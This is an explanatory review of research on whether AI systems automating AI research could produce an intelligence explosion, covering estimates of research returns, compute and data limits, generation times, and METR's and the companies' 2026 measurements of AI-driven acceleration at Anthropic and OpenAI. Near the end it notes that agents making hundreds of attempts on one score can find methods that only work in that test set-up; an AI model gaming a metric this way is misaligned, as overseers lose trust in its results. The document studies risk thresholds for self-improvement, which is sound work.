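Some past software progress may have depended on growing compute, in which case the estimates of r are too high. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes each saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, made training only about eight times more efficient.

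Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. If the trend continued to the scale of 2023, an early transformer would need about one 350th of the compute an LSTM needs. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training text also became more valuable at larger scales. In their reconstruction, efficiency doubled nearly 12 times over the whole period, and these two innovations account for more than 10 of the doublings.

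Companies kept gaining from the same two ideas because they kept training larger models. Anyone who estimates r without accounting for this attributes those gains to researchers' work. With a roughly fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have to find new ideas to replace the gains that used to come from scale.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern models trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over a standard transformer stays at a factor of two. A steep historical trend in A therefore doesn't show that today's methods are getting better.

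These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the trend has to hold up to about 100,000 times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most software progress. It adds that models had recently improved a good deal without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale would. The study is a good reason to lower estimates of r, but it can't show by how much.

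### Progress the estimates leave out

Most estimates of r cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They mostly leave out later gains from reinforcement learning and better tools. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved scores on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. If researchers produced that gain and the estimates of r omit it, those estimates are too low.

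The rate of progress matters for the same reason. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models rests on an estimate that training efficiency triples each year. Epoch AI's best guess is now closer to tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold growth produces a little over twice as many doublings a year as threefold growth, so it would roughly double r. Chan and colleagues' example uses a doubling every 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold a year, but its r comes partly from the threefold estimate.

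Counting papers could bias the estimate of r in either direction. The transformer, for example, relies on a technique that owes a lot to computer vision research, so counting only language papers leaves out some of the work behind it. If that outside research grew more slowly than the counted papers, total research effort grew more slowly than the count suggests, and the true r is higher than the estimate; if it grew faster, the true r is lower. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, which would mean their estimate based on OpenAI is too low.

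It is also unclear what A should measure. Most estimates use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently they run, and the two may improve at different rates. Neither measure fully captures capability improvements, which Tadepalli treats separately. A fixed supply of chips for experiments could also reduce the returns.

The equation may fail if research effort grows a hundredfold in months, because economists developed it for economies where research effort grows by a few per cent a year. If λ is 1, the equation implies that a million times as many researchers would immediately make progress a million times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. They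 mention an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell that limits how much research can usefully happen at once, but it is harder to fit to data.

Epoch AI concludes that faster progress makes an intelligence explosion look more likely, but dependence on scale makes it look less likely. On balance, it considers an explosion less likely than it did before looking into the evidence, but doesn't rule one out. Each correction is large enough to move r across the threshold, so a central estimate of 1.2 or even 1.9 is weak support for either side. Anyone who was confident either way about whether ideas would run out too fast should probably be less confident after seeing these numbers.

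### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing evidence, and that experiments would now be more useful. They suggest measuring how much software progress comes from better training data. A laboratory could do this by training models with old methods on new data, and with new methods on old data. If better data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider an intelligence explosion somewhat less likely, though they note, as Patel does, that AI could improve the data too.

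They also suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing their discoveries. If teams with small budgets found nearly as many useful improvements as teams with large ones, AI researchers could probably make a lot of progress without more chips. A third experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The largest tests would need as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

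A similar design could measure λ. A company could randomly assign teams either ten or a hundred AI agents per person and compare their progress over a few months. Research effort would differ between teams while they all used software of about the same quality, a kind of variation missing from the historical data. Measuring β would take longer, because A has to rise before we can tell whether the next improvements are harder to find.

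AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence without running an experiment. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about how quickly efficiency improves matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Companies could measure how quickly efficiency improves by recording how much compute each new model needs to do the same work as the one before it.

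## Limits from compute, human-only tasks and time

When r is above 1, the research equation predicts that progress will keep accelerating, but it includes only research labour. A company could have millions of AI researchers and still lack the chips to test their ideas. Some of the work might still need people, and each new model might take months to train.

### Chips for experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways AI research could run short of compute. A company may have too few chips to run its AI researchers, to test their ideas, or to train the next model. More efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers, so most of the argument is about the chips needed for experiments.

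Suppose a team has ten ideas for a better training method but only enough chips to test one. If more thinking could show which idea is most likely to work, extra labour would make up for the missing chips, and economists would call labour and compute substitutes. They would call them complements if the team could only find out by running all ten tests, because hiring a thousand more researchers would then mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

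The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where research lies between these extremes. A standard formula for research effort, giving labour (L) and compute (K) equal weight, is

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

If both start at 1 and only labour grows, the results are very different:

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 |
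| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, an explosion driven by software alone requires the usual condition, that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find in this way, a fixed team of humans would also have produced accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

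The estimate of σ is based on how much compute and labour OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee, and these companies did. The estimate is 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

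But the largest training runs were growing at the same time, and a test on a tiny model may be a poor guide to a huge one. Whitfill and Wu try a second version that counts only the experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Each such experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages, because the models grew faster than compute got cheaper. The companies kept spending more on compute relative to staff anyway, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

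The data can't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculate compute prices differently.

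The most promising way round the limit is to learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the chips that one full-size test would have needed. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But a fixed advantage of this kind raises the limit only once. To remove the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. They would also have to avoid missing ideas like the transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM was much larger in big models than in small ones. AI researchers might also find experiments and methods that use less compute, or improvements that need no experiment at all.

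Anthropic's recent experience suggests that progress doesn't depend mainly on larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). By Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, the chips OpenAI then used to run its models could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten days.

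Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company can train a fairly small final model after using a lot of compute to work out how to train it. If final runs are small compared with a company's total stock of chips, it can run many experiments close to full size, which makes the ceiling less worrying. But the algorithms that account for most recent progress may have come from large and growing budgets for experiments, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth.

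Ho and Whitfill proposed an experiment in which a company randomly gives its research teams different compute budgets. This would directly test how easily labour replaces compute. Company records would help too. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how the company allocates its compute. One snapshot isn't enough to show how easily labour replaces compute, but several years of such figures from several companies would let researchers stop assuming that research always gets a third as much compute as training.

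### Data

Training also needs data, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. That would matter a lot if better data has been a main source of past progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 the datasets drew on the whole web, and some were built with a trained filter that chose the pages that improve models most.

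Those results come from runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Patel and Han point out that large models may gain less from careful filtering, and that better designs probably helped mainly by making large models trainable at all. They didn't test synthetic data (text that models generate for training). They expect this source of progress to stall if synthetic data can't replace new human text, though they have no particular reason to think it can't.

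A shortage of text would probably hold back AI research less than it would fields with slow experiments. Chan and colleagues note that an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved, so the work produces its own data.

### Tasks that still need people

By Amdahl's law, the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how fast the whole job can be done. Tadepalli calculates how quickly that part would have to shrink for AI research to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, the compute needed to run AI has to fall fast enough and AI has to learn new research tasks fast enough, and rapid progress on one doesn't make up for too little progress on the other.

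Suppose that AI can do half of the tasks in AI research and becomes so cheap that there is no limit on how much of that half it can do. The human researchers all move to the other half. Research output can then rise by a factor of at most

(1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ)),

where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ now measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With σ at 0, this is the limit from Amdahl's law, and research doubles. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, which gives a ceiling of about six times the original output. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370 times. Partial automation could therefore speed up research enormously, but progress can't keep accelerating unless AI goes on learning the tasks that remain.

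Suppose AI keeps learning new tasks but never gets cheaper to run. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 10,000 more can never have more than 11,000 researchers' worth of labour. As AI takes on more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work. The workforce stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows.

The condition on efficiency is that the returns, r, must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

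Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and how far AI can do each one. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates how the total work is divided between short and long tasks, using the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks. On that estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needed people. If people were still doing 40% of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 16%, and another to about 6%.

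Only 46% of the growth in time horizons comes from better software, by an estimate he adopts, and the rest comes from more compute. The returns for capability are then

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5,

or 3.45 before he rounds the inputs. Here 1.31 describes how quickly the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer, while 1.93 and 0.86 are the yearly growth of the time horizon and of research staff, in natural logarithms. The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1, and both central estimates are, though only just in the case of efficiency.

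Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, the capability condition alone in 37%, the efficiency condition alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published estimates. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. If that is right, tasks that only people can do are a smaller obstacle than many sceptics think.

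Both estimates are uncertain. The efficiency figure combines four sources that differ widely. The estimated returns would rise from 1.07 to about 1.4 if the figure used only the fall in the cost of running openly available models at a fixed level of performance, and would drop to about 0.1 if it used only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale.

The capability figure relies on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Ord notes that METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, and that even an infinite time horizon would show only that a model is perfectly reliable on tasks of the same kind. Choosing which research programme to abandon might take an experienced scientist ten minutes and still be beyond a model that can work alone for a month. If the remaining human tasks are hard for reasons other than length, models with longer time horizons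 will automate fewer of them than Tadepalli's formula predicts.

He acknowledges that his model also leaves things out. It includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips for their experiments, which makes an explosion look too easy. Other omissions make an explosion look too hard. People always keep some share of the tasks in the model, so it can't represent fully automated research. And if AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would show this only as greater efficiency at one task.

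In a July 2026 paper, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek considered a wider loop in which AI improves hardware as well as software. Chan and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that fast enough automation of research in both fields could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Tadepalli, who holds chips fixed, reaches a similar conclusion about the speed of automation. Better hardware would make his efficiency condition easier to meet, because each year's chips could run more AI researchers even if the software stayed the same. Both results are theoretical and concern what is possible, and Chan and colleagues say there is still no good evidence on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

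That evidence could come from a list of the tasks in AI research, weighted by the time people spend on them and updated as AI takes them over. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories this way but has published only the totals. The full list would show whether the work left to people is shrinking by a steady proportion, as he assumes, or levelling off above zero.

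### How short the loop can get

Even with enough chips and no human-only tasks left, each cycle of self-improvement takes time. Ord calls this the generation time. Economists' equations usually treat improvement as continuous, which is why Chan and colleagues' example could include infinitely many doublings within 19 months. Such growth approaches a vertical asymptote, meaning that it passes every finite level before a fixed date.

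Ord proves that growth made up of separate rounds can become infinite in a finite time only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to more than any limit. Each gain can be small. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many rounds then fit into 24 months, and AI would become infinitely capable by that date even if each round added only one point to its score.

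If each round takes at least a month, there is no longer an asymptote. However large the gain per round, the AI's ability never becomes infinite at a particular date. The rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then a month each, so a company completes 17 of them in three years. If each round doubles the AI's ability, the AI ends up about 131,000 times as capable as it began.

Generation time must also fall quickly. If successive generations took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the time per generation would shrink towards zero. But the first hundred generations would take just over five years and the first ten thousand nearly ten, and the total would keep rising without limit.

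Growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising like this for a year, the measure would increase about 310-fold, compared with about threefold at a steady 10% a month. Yet it would still be finite on any given date. Rising growth rates are therefore not enough to conclude that an asymptote lies ahead.

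Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum, because every way of improving AI includes steps that take time. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades, and improving the first stage of training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it will probably run out of gains soon unless the model itself changes. Ord finds it plausible that progress will speed up as AI takes over the improvement loop, settle into much faster exponential growth once the loop can't get any shorter, and then level off as AI approaches some upper limit.

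### Training runs and other waits

The training run is probably the longest wait in the software loop. Three-month runs allow at most four generations a year. At ten times the starting pace in Chan and colleagues' example, efficiency would double nearly 27 times a year, so each new model would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the last. Ord's theorem doesn't rule that out, but researchers would have to find all the improvements for each new model before anyone had trained a full-size model with any of them.

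A company can avoid much of the wait for a new model by giving a finished one further training or better tools. More efficient methods also reduce the training needed to reach a given level, so a company could choose a shorter run instead of a better model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Some abilities may depend on the first stage of training, in which case further training would bring smaller and smaller gains until the company trained a new model from scratch.

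More chips can shorten a training run only up to a point, because each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the previous one. Trammell (2026) calls this serial depth in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but past that point, finishing any one of them sooner takes faster chips or better methods.

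Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, both for the first stage of training and for later reinforcement learning. Steadily falling times would be a clear sign that the self-improvement loop was getting shorter. If the times stayed near three months while models improved at the usual rate, forecasts of the most sudden progress would look much less likely.

### A million researchers at once

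Doubling a bakery's workers and ovens produces at least twice as much bread, but doubling a research team may produce no extra knowledge. If both halves of the team make the same discovery, the second copy is nearly worthless. Trammell argues that the usual models of research allow for some of this duplication but still assume that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone likes. Ho and Whitfill also object to this assumption.

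Researchers have to learn from earlier results to choose what to try, because they can't try everything at once. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could be only 0 or 1, storing every possible version of the model would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

He proposes treating the ability to use many researchers at once as a technology that can improve. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which divides a project between them and combines their work. The effect of full automation then depends on how quickly such technology advances. If it keeps up with the growth in AI researchers, the usual models are right. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than AI software as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves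 only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

This weakens the evidence from estimates of r. A value below 1 still rules out an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, but a value above 1 no longer establishes that there would be one, because the past data come from a time when companies were probably short of researchers, not of ways to organise them.

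Trammell doesn't claim that the limit is close. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share complete records of their work, so switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. He thinks their similarity is a severe weakness now, but expects that developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than people. Each AI researcher could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without increasing the number of researchers.

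He suggests an experiment that would be much cheaper than training a leading model. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. The results would show the point at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that point moves. His model depends on this rate, which almost nobody has studied.

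### Which limits would stop acceleration

Most of these limits would stop sustained acceleration only under particular conditions.

| Limit | Would prevent sustained acceleration if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for experiments | Useful tests must stay near full size, and researchers don't keep getting better at learning from smaller ones | Progress is slower for a given number of researchers |
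| Data | Models can't learn enough from text they generate or from their own experiments | Progress slows mainly in fields with slow feedback |
| Human-only tasks | AI learns the remaining tasks too slowly | Acceleration comes later |
| Training runs and other waits | The gain from each round stops growing once the loop can't get shorter | Growth can still outpace an exponential, but without an asymptote |
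| Parallel research | Methods for using many researchers at once improve too slowly | The explosion is delayed or slower |

A limit that stops acceleration might still allow a brief intelligence explosion. If AI learned to do 90% of research tasks but never the rest, Tadepalli's ceiling would allow a very large speed-up before progress levelled off. A three-month training run rules out an asymptote, but a decade's progress could still happen in a year if each new model is a big enough advance on the last.

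A shortage of chips for experiments is the limit most likely to prevent even a brief explosion. If σ for labour and compute is 0.5 and the two carry equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double research effort. If σ is close to zero, extra researchers would add almost nothing. But this ceiling assumes a fixed stock of chips. Each new data centre would raise it, so progress would then depend on how fast companies could build data centres and fill them with chips.

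## What measurements inside AI companies show

If AI were starting to speed up its own development, AI companies would see it first, because their researchers use new models before customers do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI now does. Anthropic also let METR study the internal data behind its estimate that the company's pace of progress has roughly doubled.

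### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

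The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged the factor to be about 2, though it wouldn't be surprised if the truth were nearer 1.3 or 3.

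The result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone would fit a simpler explanation, in which Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump and progress then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models' scores are hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

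All of this evidence comes from well-specified tasks with clear answers. A model could improve twice as fast at those tasks without improving twice as fast at running a project or judging a research proposal. Models also already score close to the maximum on many of the tests, so further gains would barely show.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible, since a detailed account of what sped up its research would help a rival. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so it might not have settled the matter.

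METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. None of this is a reason to think METR's estimate is wrong, but readers have to take more of it on trust than they would with an ordinary scientific paper.

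### A threshold at two

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, so it matters to the company whether the true figure is just under or just over that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that to meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, say, more compute. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

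In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version Anthropic showed METR gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

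METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra reads the November assessment as showing that Anthropic has now crossed it. In a filing for its stock-market listing that same week, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

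The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can tell whether the company is above or below 2. A rule that depends on such an exact number will probably leave room for argument until well after the company has passed it.

### How much of the acceleration is AI's doing

METR guesses that AI is responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Anthropic's old pace is 1, so the acceleration is the extra 0.9, and the pace due to AI is

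1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace. AI's contribution alone would multiply the old pace by about 1.7, whether the causes of the acceleration are added together or multiplied (1.9^0.8, or about 1.67). If AI were responsible for only half of the acceleration, that factor would be 1.45. Applying the 80% share to the figure of 1.4 for all developers gives 1.3.

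The 80% is much less certain than the 1.9. METR calls it substantially uncertain, and the public version omits most of the reasoning behind it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) mentions faster growth in training compute as one of the causes METR could rule out. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. In interviews, METR found that AI still can't make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

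Cotra reasons that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Model capabilities grow because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve faster to make up the difference. They have to improve three times as fast if they normally supply half of the growth in capabilities, and 2.5 times as fast if they normally supply two-thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

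Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate for today to about 10 times as much labour, as if every researcher did ten days' work each day. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about 12 times.

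The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The square root comes from assuming that labour can replace compute moderately well, and Whitfill and Wu found that the historical data can't establish whether it can. Even a hundredfold increase might not have doubled the pace if labour were a poorer substitute for compute, while much less than a tenfold increase would have been enough if it were a better one. Cotra herself says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

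### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a rapid change in how the company works, and OpenAI's September account of its own research is similar.

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times that in the second quarter of 2026 |
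| Anthropic | Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work led by AI | 1% in March 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time per workday of human labour | Under one workday before June 2026 | 3.1 workdays in mid-August 2026 |

The share of work led by AI is the measure most relevant to self-improvement, because it concerns who directs the work rather than who types it. It is hard to extrapolate from only two data points. A straight line through them reaches 51% in January 2027, while a standard S-curve reaches 92%. The share also depends on how the company distinguishes leading a piece of work from carrying it out.

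OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, though they also had a lot more compute. Fewer of them were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding help sessions. High-level planning was still a tiny part of agents' work.

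OpenAI has also given a model a "High" rating for self-improvement for the first time. Under the 2025 version of its safety framework, this means the model helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024. The next level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, which is far beyond what METR found at Anthropic.

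OpenAI's next set of figures, published in November, shows that agents' success rates vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A new training method may need both kinds of work before it is useful, so poor performance at one can delay the whole project.

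### Why code counts and staff surveys can mislead

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in its code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A model that writes wordy code would inflate the count. OpenAI's measure, running time, can also overstate output. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 workdays of running time as research output, but an agent that spends eight hours on an idea a good researcher would have dropped in ten minutes adds a full workday to the total.

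Code counts are still somewhat informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated what the eightfold increase would mean for a researcher's total output under several standard economic models. If each line is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025, coding agents more than double that output in every model. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. The assumption about quality is the obvious one to question, although many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own.

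Surveys have a different weakness, because people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI.

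Those tools are now very old, so the trial is almost no guide to how much AI helps today. Its lasting finding is the gap between how much programmers believed AI helped them and the measured effect. Fair comparisons also get harder to run as the tools improve. METR's newer data pointed towards a speed-up, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. They held back tasks they might have had to do unaided, presumably the ones on which AI would have helped most.

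In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was 4 times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, on the most straightforward reading, this would mean AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post calls that very unlikely. An engineer might well write a program in a quarter of the time but take just as long to decide which program to write.

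In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier survey as evidence that its models couldn't yet automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, such as its own tests of the model. Surveys of this kind can therefore mislead by making AI look more useful than it is or by making its effects look too small to be dangerous.

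Benchmark scores don't depend on people estimating their own productivity, which is a good reason to give METR's figure of 1.9 more weight than the factors of 8, 4 or 12. But they don't show what caused the improvement, so METR still had to rely on interviews and internal records to estimate AI's share.

### Tests of research ability

Anthropic also tests how well each new model does on a research problem. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test has a fixed goal that a computer can check, and self-improvement already works best on goals of this kind.

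A more ambitious experiment, also from April 2026, concerned an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers score a method by how much it closes the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 points, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would close half of the gap.

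Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and decided how to score it.

That is an impressive result, but a major limitation is that the method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses. Agents that make hundreds of attempts to improve one score can find a method that works in that particular test set-up and in few others, and a human researcher might have noticed this sooner. The comparison is also uneven, because two people working for a week put in perhaps a tenth of the agents' hours.

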